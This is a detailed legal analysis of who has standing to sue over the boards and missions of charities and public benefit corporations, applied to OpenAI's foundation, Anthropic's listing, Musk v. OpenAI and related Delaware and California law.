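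The attorney general had already reviewed the plan and decided not to sue because he concluded that the changes would not harm the public interest. He had not given the three trustees permission to sue either. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) wrote that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. Donors had given money for a particular purpose, and a charity can't use it for a different one just because that would also benefit the public.

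A similar argument could arise at an AI charity if donors gave money for AI safety research and most of the directors later decided that building more capable models would do more good. Even if those directors were correct about the benefits, a dissenting director could argue that they had no right to use the money that way. The outcome would depend on how broadly the charity's documents and fundraising had described its purpose.

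Traynor let the three trustees sue. He reasoned that a charity's trustees are few, have a duty to manage it, and are in the best position to notice wrongdoing. The attorney general would still take part in the case to represent the public. The court decided only that the trustees could try to prove the college had abandoned its purpose, not whether it had.

McComb, the dissenting judge, thought a majority of the board ran the college and that nothing in the corporations code let a minority challenge its decisions in court. On his view, the trustees' only recourse was to persuade the attorney general, who had already turned them down, so they would have had no remedy.

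California's legislature adopted the majority's approach when it rewrote the state's nonprofit law in 1978. Section 5142 now lets any director or officer of a California charity sue to stop or correct a breach of charitable trust, or to recover damages for one. It gives the same right to the charity, a member suing in its name, a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general and a relator. Section 5233 has a similar list of plaintiffs for self-dealing cases, but a director or other private plaintiff must bring the attorney general into the case.

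OpenAI's parent charity is a Delaware corporation, so it probably falls outside section 5142 for the same reason it falls outside California's election procedure. Holt is easier to apply to it because Traynor relied on the general law of charitable trusts as well as the code. A Delaware charity would still object that, under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governs whether its directors can sue one another.

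### Directors who lose their seats during a suit

A board can often remove a director who sues it. If removal also ended the lawsuit, the accused directors could escape the case by voting the plaintiff out.

Debra Turner was one of five directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a California charity named after her late partner. She opposed a settlement with his son, who threatened to contest the trust that was to fund the foundation. The other directors approved it, and in May 2017 she sued them for breach of charitable trust and self-dealing. She also asked the court to remove them. At the board's election that November, the four nominated one another and left her out. They then argued that she could not continue the case because she was no longer a director.

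Two lower courts agreed with the defendants. The Court of Appeal compared Turner to a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf and must keep owning shares until the case ends. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023).

Guerrero's first reason was the wording. The nonprofit statutes specify who may "bring" an action, while the rule for stockholders covers suits "instituted or maintained". She also reasoned that a stockholder who sells has no further financial interest in the company, whereas charity directors mostly serve unpaid because they care about the cause, and still care about it after losing an election.

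Some of the directors being sued proposed a compromise under which a former director could continue her lawsuit only with detailed evidence that the board had removed her to block it. Guerrero rejected it because such evidence is hard to get and the courts would have to hold extra hearings about motives. Under her ruling, even a director who resigns can continue a case they started while in office.

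The Supreme Court decided only that Turner could continue her claims about what her former colleagues had done. The ruling did not put her back on the board. She had lost her seat in an ordinary election, and the court did not consider whether that election was valid. To regain the seat, she would have needed a separate reason to invalidate the vote.

Turner protects plaintiffs only if they were directors when the suit began. The American Law Institute's restatement of charity law, which Guerrero discusses, would also let former directors start a suit if they lost their seats for trying to address the alleged harm. The Kirby siblings sued after their removal, and Walsh still let them question Fred's conduct, but they were also claiming their seats.

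The three directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 would have been better placed to sue over the charity's assets if they had filed before resigning. Under the California rule, they could then have continued the case after leaving the board, though they would still have needed to persuade a court to apply that rule to a Delaware charity.

### Suing with the attorney general's permission

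In California, someone with no position at a charity can apply to the attorney general for relator status and sue in the name of the people of the state. The applicant sends the application to the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. If the attorney general approves, the relator must guarantee payment of all costs of the case and may not recover lawyers' fees even after winning.

The attorney general also keeps control of the lawsuit. The relator can't change the complaint without the attorney general's approval and has to report every step in the case. The attorney general can take over the lawsuit or drop it at any stage, and could do so if the case becomes politically awkward.

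Relator status lets a person sue over a breach of charitable trust or self-dealing. It does not seem to let them ask a court to remove a charity's director, because section 5223 does not list relators among those who can. Guerrero noted this gap in Turner. An outsider who wants a director removed would therefore have to persuade the attorney general to bring the case.

### Donors, employees and the public

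A donor who gives money to a charity outright normally gives up control over the money. The Marks opinion quotes an older Delaware decision, Wier, for the rule that neither such a donor nor the donor's heirs have standing to sue over how the charity uses the gift. The same principle prevented Mary Marks from relying on her husband's estate. He had created the foundation, but his position in it did not pass to his heirs, because membership in a nonstock corporation can't be inherited unless its documents allow it.

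In a case about gifts to the University of Bridgeport, the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled by a narrow majority that donors could not sue a charity for ignoring the conditions they had attached to their gifts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity*. Two dissenting judges objected that charities could now double-cross donors unless an elected attorney general intervened.

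Donors can protect themselves in advance through a gift agreement. The agreement might require the charity to return the money if it abandons safety research, which would give the donor the kind of interest that section 5142 recognises. It could also promise the donor regular reports. Neither term would let the donor contest a board election, however, because neither gives the donor a right to vote for directors.

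Employees are in a weaker position than donors with such agreements. In California, a charity's officers can sue under section 5142, so a chief executive who discovers that directors are diverting money has a claim even without a board seat, but a researcher at the same charity does not. Employees can take evidence to the attorney general, as former OpenAI employees did when they petitioned against its restructuring, or apply to become relators. Members of the public have the same two options, and neither group can contest a board seat.

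### Whether more people should be able to sue

Restricting standing protects charities from people who would use the courts to harass them. Legal fees take money away from a charity's work, and if everyone who might benefit from a charity could sue, billions of people could sue one whose mission is to help all of humanity. Some would sincerely disagree about the mission, while others might be commercial rivals hoping to slow the charity down. An attorney general can reject weak complaints before the charity spends much on them.

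The usual reply is that attorneys general rarely act. In Turner, California's attorney general supported the ousted director and told the court that his office could not police the state's charities by itself. More than 110,000 charities with over $850 billion in assets had registered there. The Court of Appeal ruled against Turner but recognised that a shortage of staff and money, or political concerns, could keep the office from investigating respectable trustees.

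Delaware's attorney general had made a similar point in Oberly, arguing that a charity's beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh answered that Delaware law gives the attorney general the job of protecting them. He added that an attorney general who doesn't challenge a self-interested deal by directors in effect approves it for the beneficiaries. An overworked office could therefore approve a bad deal by not noticing it.

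These arguments show that attorneys general have limited resources, but they don't measure how often the offices act. Delaware's attorney general did oppose backdating an election at the tiny Marks foundation. But Mary Marks had notified the office herself, which a charity director with something to hide would not do.

Fear of harassment justifies barring lawsuits by the general public, but does little to justify barring those by directors. As Guerrero pointed out, few directors sue their colleagues, those who do had a duty to the charity when they filed, and any money they win goes to the charity. California's approach of letting insiders sue and screening outsiders therefore seems sensible. But it works only if at least one director or officer is willing to object. If they all agree on a doubtful plan, outsiders still depend on the attorney general.

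### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court in Northern California a few months later, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reported. He argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them.

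Musk's old board seat gave him little basis for a claim, because the rule in Turner requires a plaintiff to be a director when the case begins, and he had left six years before he sued. His case depended on his donations, which he said he had made on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public. If so, they might have created a charitable trust that he could enforce as the person who set it up. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

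Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk proceed on that theory. Before trial, she rejected OpenAI's argument that he had lost the right to sue by sending money through an intermediary. She also refused to end the case early for having been filed too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that Musk's account placed the charitable trust claim within the three-year limit, so a jury had to decide whether that account was true.

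Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also wanted Brockman removed. These removals would have been a remedy for misconduct, much like the power over a "faithless fiduciary" that Walsh described in Oberly. Musk did not need to show that either man's appointment was improper, and he did not ask the court to decide that.

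On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to decide differently, but she agreed with it the same day. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

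The three claims probably had different time limits, although most reports mention a single three-year limit. The news site devtake lists cut-off dates of August 5, 2021, November 14, 2021, and August 5, 2022. The two August dates are exactly a year apart, which suggests that one of the claims had a two-year limit. The jury found all three claims late.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and had said that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view. When Musk should have sued depends on what happened and when, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that Gonzalez Rogers had yet to issue a written ruling.

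The jurors answered only questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not decide OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival company. Both sides overstated the verdict. Musk said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that the two men had stolen a charity, while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts".

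The case is also weak support for donors who want to sue in future. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk go to trial as a donor, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and Musk lost before anyone tested his theory on the facts. A donor with a written agreement about how a charity must use the money would find it much easier to make a case than one relying on years-old emails and conversations.

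The verdict also did not affect who can contest a seat on the board of OpenAI's charity. Musk was not claiming a seat, and no one asked the court to apply section 225. If the charity's directors removed a colleague, that colleague and any director who thought the removal invalid could still go to the Court of Chancery. Delaware's attorney general could ask to join them, but Musk would have no more right to bring the case than any other former donor.

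## Who can sue over the board of a benefit corporation

An attorney general represents the public's interest in a charity but has no such role at a public benefit corporation (PBC). Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they would have no direct authority over a PBC board that put profit ahead of its purpose, except in cases of criminal activity. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to stockholders, and Delaware law makes it much easier for them to sue over a board seat than over the mission.

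### What the directors owe

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance investors' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated public benefit, but it does not set how much weight each must get. A board could therefore meet this requirement whether it delays an AI model for safety reasons or releases the same model to keep up with a competitor.

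Section 365(b) gives the public no right to sue over the company's mission, though someone injured by an AI product may still sue the company for negligence. The section also contains a safe harbor that protects directors' decisions when they are informed and disinterested.

Section 365(c) also protects directors who own the company's stock. Their ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. A director with a large shareholding can therefore count as disinterested when deciding whether safety justifies a loss of revenue.

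The subsection also limits what a successful plaintiff could recover. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance the required interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter has the usual clause excusing damages, a stockholder could at most win an order blocking or undoing the decision. Winning would not by itself remove a director, since removal under section 225(c) requires a separate case.

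### The stake needed to sue over the mission

Section 367 bars any action to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs, individually or together, own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need only 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The threshold is based on share ownership, so non-voting stock should count too.

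Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Tech Portal reported an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares. At that price, the two tests work out very differently:

| Test | Value of stock | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of outstanding shares | About $22 billion | About 265 million |
| $2 million of stock | $2 million | 24,097 |

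The smaller holding is about one share in every 550,000. A hundred employees or small investors with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, could meet it together. The number of shares required depends on the market price when they sue. They would need 20,000 shares at $100 each, or 40,000 at $50.

Before the listing, only the 2% test applied. Amazon and Google, whose stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, could have met it alone, but hardly any individual could. The listing therefore lowered the stake needed to sue over the company's mission from billions of dollars to $2 million. OpenAI Group is still private, so its stockholders need 2%.

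Section 367 leaves in place the rules for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. One of those rules, section 327, further limits new investors by requiring the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November could not bring a derivative suit over a model the company released that summer.

### Whether a suit over a seat needs the same stake

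Section 225(a), in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, lets "any stockholder" sue over who holds a board seat, so owning one Anthropic share should be enough. The stockholder need not have had a vote on that seat, so an ordinary investor should be able to challenge the election of a director whom Anthropic's trust chose. The rule was the same before the listing, but now anyone with a brokerage account can become a stockholder.

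Section 361 supports this reading. It applies the whole corporation law to PBCs, except where the PBC subchapter imposes an additional or different requirement. Section 367 imposes one, but only on a suit "to enforce the balancing requirement". A stockholder who argues that a removal lacked enough votes is asking the court to count votes, as it would at a company with no public mission.

A company trying to block such a suit could point out that section 367 has been broadened. An earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits. The current version covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", and Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) describes the threshold as equally broad. But the new wording expands only the forms of lawsuit covered, and the section still applies only to plaintiffs enforcing the balancing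 requirement. This reading rests on the text, since no known decision applies section 367 to a section 225 case.

A small stockholder can't get around the threshold by disputing who holds a board seat, either. *Validity of Written Consent of Minor in Lieu of Shareholder Meeting* (2006), a post on a Delaware litigation blog, describes a case in which the court refused to consider even prior findings that a director had breached fiduciary duties. A complaint that a director ignored AI safety would be equally irrelevant to who won the vote.

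The two subjects could still overlap. Suppose a PBC's board issues voting shares to a friendly investor just before a contested election and says it did so to protect the mission. Under Coster v. UIP, the directors would have to justify interfering with the vote. A stockholder with one share could challenge the election, and section 367 should not stop the case, because the directors, not the stockholder, are relying on the mission. The directors might reply that section 365(b) treats their duties as satisfied. If a court accepted that argument, stockholders' votes would have less protection at a PBC than at an ordinary company, an odd result for a provision about balancing interests. The question appears undecided.

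### The first ruling on a PBC board's duties

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its courts did not directly address the duties of PBC directors until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The company in that case, MPower, lends money to international students. In early 2025 it was short of cash, and two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered to rescue it.

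In return, the lenders could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%, and a separate agreement let them appoint seven directors. The chief executive and a company lawyer recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock asked for one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote.

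Investors holding nearly 30% of the common stock, well above the section 367 threshold, sued. They argued that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for stockholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Cook (2026) held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* that price is not the single aim of PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance it against other interests.

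He then dismissed the case under the safe harbor. The investors had to allege facts showing that the committee fell outside it, and they had conceded that its members were disinterested and not grossly negligent. Cook equated a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" with waste, which means giving something away for essentially nothing, but MPower had received a loan it badly needed. The claim that the lenders had helped the directors breach their duties also failed, because there was no breach.

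The investors objected on financial grounds to the dilution of their shares, and their complaint did not allege that the deal would harm students. They first argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, and Cook rejected this as too late and unsupported. Not For Private Gain stated in 2025 that no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's mission. The MPower ruling does not change that, and no later decision enforcing one has been found.

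One passage could make such a case harder to win. Cook wrote that even under a stricter standard of review, the plaintiffs would have to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the three interests they must balance. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) interprets this as requiring a failure on all three. On that reading, a board that studied its finances closely but never looked at safety would be protected, and very little of the duty to balance would remain. But the investors had alleged nothing about two of the interests, so Cook did not need to decide whether ignoring one is enough, and a later court could hold that it is.

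A better-prepared plaintiff would start with section 220, which lets stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. Cook criticised the MPower investors for not using it. If Anthropic's board papers showed that the directors approved a release without asking for any safety evaluation, a stockholder could argue that the decision was uninformed. The claim would probably fail if the papers showed that the directors had read the evaluation and gone ahead anyway.

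### Benefit enforcement proceedings in other states

Many other states base their laws on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that the nonprofit B Lab promoted. Under the template, complaints about the mission go through a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. The plaintiff can claim that the company failed to pursue its public benefit or that its directors broke their duties under the benefit corporation law. The table shows the template rather than any one state's law, because states have changed parts of it.

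| Person | Seat: Delaware section 225 | Mission: Delaware section 367 | Mission: model legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholder | Any holding | 2%, or $2 million of stock if listed and less than 2% | 2% of a class or series |
| Director without stock | Can sue | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Owner of 5% of a parent company | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Public | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | Only if the company's documents allow it |

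Under the model legislation, a director can sue over the board's neglect of the mission without owning any shares, much as a director of a California charity can. At a Delaware PBC, an outvoted director who owns no stock can contest a colleague's election but cannot sue over the mission. Anthropic's trust is in much the same position. Its single Class T share makes it a stockholder under section 225, but the share has no economic rights and so probably has no market value to count towards the $2 million threshold.

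Small investors in a large listed company can sue more easily under Delaware law, because the model legislation has no $2 million alternative to its 2 percent ownership threshold. Almost no one can afford 2 percent of a class of stock in a trillion-dollar company. The model legislation also protects the company from damages for failing to create a public benefit, so a plaintiff's main hope is again a court order. Neither system gives members of the public an automatic right to sue.

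### How a company can drop its benefit status

Stockholders can lose the right to enforce a mission if the company stops being a benefit corporation. Delaware once required a supermajority of stockholders to approve that step but repealed the requirement in 2020, as Gibson Dunn explains. The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies. The board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold or gives a class of stock its own vote.

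Under that default rule, the 50.1% vote that Anthropic gave its co-founders would be enough for stockholder approval. The board would still have to propose the amendment, and if all seven directors voted, a majority would have to include at least one of the four elected by the trust.

A stockholder whose holding is too small to sue over neglect of the mission could still use section 225(b), which has no minimum holding, to challenge the vote on an amendment that removed the mission. The claim would have to concern the vote itself, such as whether the company counted invalid shares. If the amendment passed properly, the court could not restore the mission merely because it was a good one.

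A benefit corporation may give up its status with little public notice, as Elon Musk's xAI did. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", a phrase that also appears in the model legislation. Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up the status about two months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and MediaPost reported the change only the following year.

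The model legislation requires a two-thirds vote of each class of stock to end benefit status, which is more than Delaware requires. A minority can block the change only if it holds more than a third of some class. A founder and a few allied investors can often put together two-thirds of a private company's stock, and customers or researchers who joined because of the mission have no vote unless they own shares.

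Section 363 of Delaware's corporation law bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a public benefit corporation, so OpenAI could not merge its parent charity into OpenAI Group.

### Whether the form constrains directors or shields them

*Not For Private Gain* called a PBC's duty to its mission "toothless in practice", and the court record supports that description. Anthropic told investors in its offering documents that its board is protected from liability for informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its progress at least every two years, but the law does not require an independent audit of the mission, and the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Fortune (2026) reported that Jesse Fried,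 a Harvard law professor who studies companies with mission guardians, thinks OpenAI's conversion to a PBC did not solve its underlying problem.

Others see a practical use for the form. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price. The MPower ruling, which came a few months before that article, strengthens his point. Simmerman, who helped draft Anthropic's trust, and her colleagues conclude that the ruling gives PBC boards "significant protection and flexibility".

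Gadinis's example shows that a PBC's board may turn down a lucrative offer but does not have to. The same safe harbor would protect directors who took Musk's money after an informed and disinterested discussion. It is valuable to directors who already want to put safety ahead of revenue, because stockholders will find it hard to hold them liable for doing so, but it also protects directors who care little about the mission. A stockholder who wants different decisions has a better chance of getting them by replacing directors than by suing over how the board balanced competing interests.

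## OpenAI's foundation and its agreements with attorneys general

Attorneys general have no general power over a public benefit corporation, but they can reach OpenAI Group through the charity that controls it. The OpenAI Foundation elects Group's directors through the stock it holds, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation.

The charity once controlled the business more directly. It owned the company that managed the for-profit entities, whose agreements put the mission ahead of profit (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the charity to make grants in fields such as health care and education. Chan Loui and Horwitz objected that a charity can change its purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that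 OpenAI's probably had not (*OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

The two attorneys general then negotiated the terms. California's Rob Bonta agreed to a memorandum of understanding with the charity on October 27, 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return. Both offices agreed not to oppose the restructuring, but neither endorsed it.

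### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds that stock. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), citing Group's charter, explains that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can also remove a director.

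| Board | Who fills a seat | Who can remove a director |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its sitting directors | Its sitting directors, by majority under the 2016 bylaws |
| OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board, through Class N stock | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the stockholders' votes (at most a third of the board in 12 months) |

If the Foundation's 2016 bylaws still apply on this point, six of its 11 directors can remove a fellow director. Neither attorney general has a vote on who serves on the Foundation's board. Removing a Group director could take only four votes, because under Delaware's default rules six of the 11 Foundation directors make a quorum and a majority of those six can decide.

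The other stockholders would find removal much harder. According to OpenAI, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need about 90% of the shares it did not hold, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Later share sales will have changed these figures.

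The stockholders' power to remove directors may also be partly invalid. Class N appears to fall under the class rule in section 141(k), which would let only the Foundation remove directors without cause. VAALCO's charter clause failed because it contradicted the same section. The Foundation, or a director whom the stockholders removed without cause, could raise this in a section 225 case. OpenAI might answer that the charter created the Foundation's right and could therefore limit it, but section 141(k) has no such exception. The clause is safer for removal for cause, which the class rule does not cover.

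### Where each commitment is written

OpenAI's commitments are spread over a corporate charter, a board resolution, private contracts and the two attorneys general's documents.

| Commitment | Where it is written | Who can enforce it, and how | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Group's charter; both attorneys general's documents | Stockholders, by suing to block a decision; the Foundation, by replacing directors; an attorney general, through the Foundation | Group's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval |
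| The safety committee can halt a release | A Foundation board resolution; a contract with Group; both attorneys general's documents | The Foundation, by seeking a court order under the contract; an attorney general, through the Foundation | The Foundation for the resolution; the Foundation and Group for the contract |
| Most Group directors are independent, and two Foundation directors stay off Group's board | Both attorneys general's documents | An attorney general, by seeking an order to comply | OpenAI, with the attorney general's agreement |
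| Notice of major changes | Both attorneys general's documents | An attorney general, by seeking an order to delay the change | OpenAI, with the attorney general's agreement |

A charter amendment that removed the safety rule would break OpenAI's promise to California even if Group's board, its stockholders and the Foundation all approved it.

OpenAI Group's directors usually balance the mission against stockholders' returns, but the company's charter forbids this on questions of safety and security. When the directors decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, they may not consider the revenue that a delay would cost.

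The statute's balancing requirement has no stated exception for charters, so a stockholder who lost money through a delay could argue that this clause is contrary to law. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. OpenAI could also argue that the balancing requirement does not specify how much weight each interest gets. No known court decision settles the question.

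It is also unclear whether a stockholder would need the 2% stake required by section 367 to enforce the clause. A smaller stockholder could argue that the requirement covers only suits over balancing, and that the clause forbids balancing. Group would reply that the clause only adjusts the balance, so the requirement still applies.

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a Group director but can attend all of Group's board meetings as an observer. The committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

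The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the charity's board passed in September 2024. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety. OpenAI has published neither document, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval. If Group ignored the committee, the Foundation could ask a court to enforce the contract, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on Group's board.

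The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. It must also send the attorney general material amendments to the contract promptly, but not necessarily in advance. Neither provision gives the attorney general a veto.

A majority of Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship. Sam Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so the board easily meets the first condition.

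The second part is more doubtful. Not For Private Gain counted a majority of the directors as having business ties to OpenAI, such as running companies that are its customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, evidence in Musk's lawsuit showed that the director Adam D'Angelo owned equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The memorandum's wording leaves the judgment about a director to the board, and an attorney general who disagreed with the board would have to overcome that wording.

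**Notice.** The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of Group
- a change to the mission in Group's charter
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But under the memorandum, an objection from the attorney general does not block the change. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to block it, most likely by arguing that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty to the charity.

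Advance notice to the attorney general matters most for the Class N stock, which the Foundation's board can decide to give up under the memorandum. Giving it up would presumably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would have three weeks' notice before the Foundation lost its power over Group.

### How a promise to a regulator differs from a charter term

A charter term can determine whether an act is legally valid, while a promise to a regulator normally creates only a duty to keep it. For example, the charter gives Group's other stockholders no right to elect a director of their own. If they did so anyway, the Foundation could ask the Court of Chancery to declare that this person held no seat.

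If the Foundation appointed Kolter to Group's board, it would break its promise to both attorneys general. But unless Group's charter or bylaws also forbade the appointment, he would be a validly appointed director and his votes would count. Bonta's office could ask a court to order the Foundation to remove him, but he would keep the seat until the Foundation did so.

The California memorandum is easier to enforce than an informal assurance. OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes, which makes it harder to argue that a case belongs in Delaware. The memorandum specifies no fines or other remedies, so the attorney general would probably ask for an order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised. It gives no one else a right to enforce it, including former employees and the groups that campaigned for its terms.

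The named parties to the California agreement are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls, is not a named party, although many of the promises concern what it will do, such as publishing a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. If Group failed to publish the report, Bonta's office would have its clearest claim against the Foundation, which would then have to use its control over Group to get the report published.

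The promise is more durable than a charter term in one respect. OpenAI's boards and stockholders can together amend Group's charter, but the memorandum ends only if the Foundation and the attorney general both agree in writing. A future attorney general could still agree to end it, or not enforce it.

Bonta also agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could revive his objections. But by then a court would probably hesitate to reverse the whole restructuring, because investors have bought shares in reliance on it.

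OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. California's memorandum requires Group to publish these principles. Delaware's terms go further and require Group to use them in carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but acknowledged that the promise would have to be in Group's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally.

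### The vote needed to dismiss the chief executive

While the attorneys general were securing these commitments, OpenAI changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. Previously a simple majority of the charity's board could do so, but bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of Group's non-employee directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reported the change from documents in the Musk trial, including an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk.

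Group's board has grown since that report. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez, the head of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026.

| | May 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group directors with a vote | 7 | 9 |
| Non-employee directors | 6 | 8 |
| Simple majority of non-employees | 4 | 5 |
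| Two-thirds of non-employees | 4 | 6 |
| Refusals needed to keep the chief executive | 3 | 3 |

In May the two-thirds rule required no more votes than a simple majority of the same six people. It now requires one more than a majority. According to Shopifreaks' article, Schizer's view is that Altman needed only two other directors to block a two-thirds vote. That is consistent with counting all seven directors, since five votes would be needed to pass and Altman's own vote would count toward blocking. If the rule excludes employees, as the same article says, he needed three other directors.

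The rule's effect depends heavily on who is on the board. OpenAI's 2023 board had three non-employees, so if the same rule had applied, two of them could have dismissed Altman without Ilya Sutskever's vote. On today's board, six directors would have to agree to dismiss him. The rule also prevents a small meeting from deciding the matter. Without it, three directors could dismiss him at a meeting attended by only five of the nine.

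The rule is probably valid, since section 141(k) does not cover officers. DarrowEverett's *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman’s Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster* explains that section 142(b) leaves their removal to the board or the bylaws. Bylaws can require more than a simple majority. A challenger would have a better argument against excluding employees from the vote, because only a charter can give some directors more votes than others. OpenAI could answer that the bylaw only names the group that decides on one officer and leaves directors' general voting power unchanged. Section 142(b) seems broad enough to allow that.

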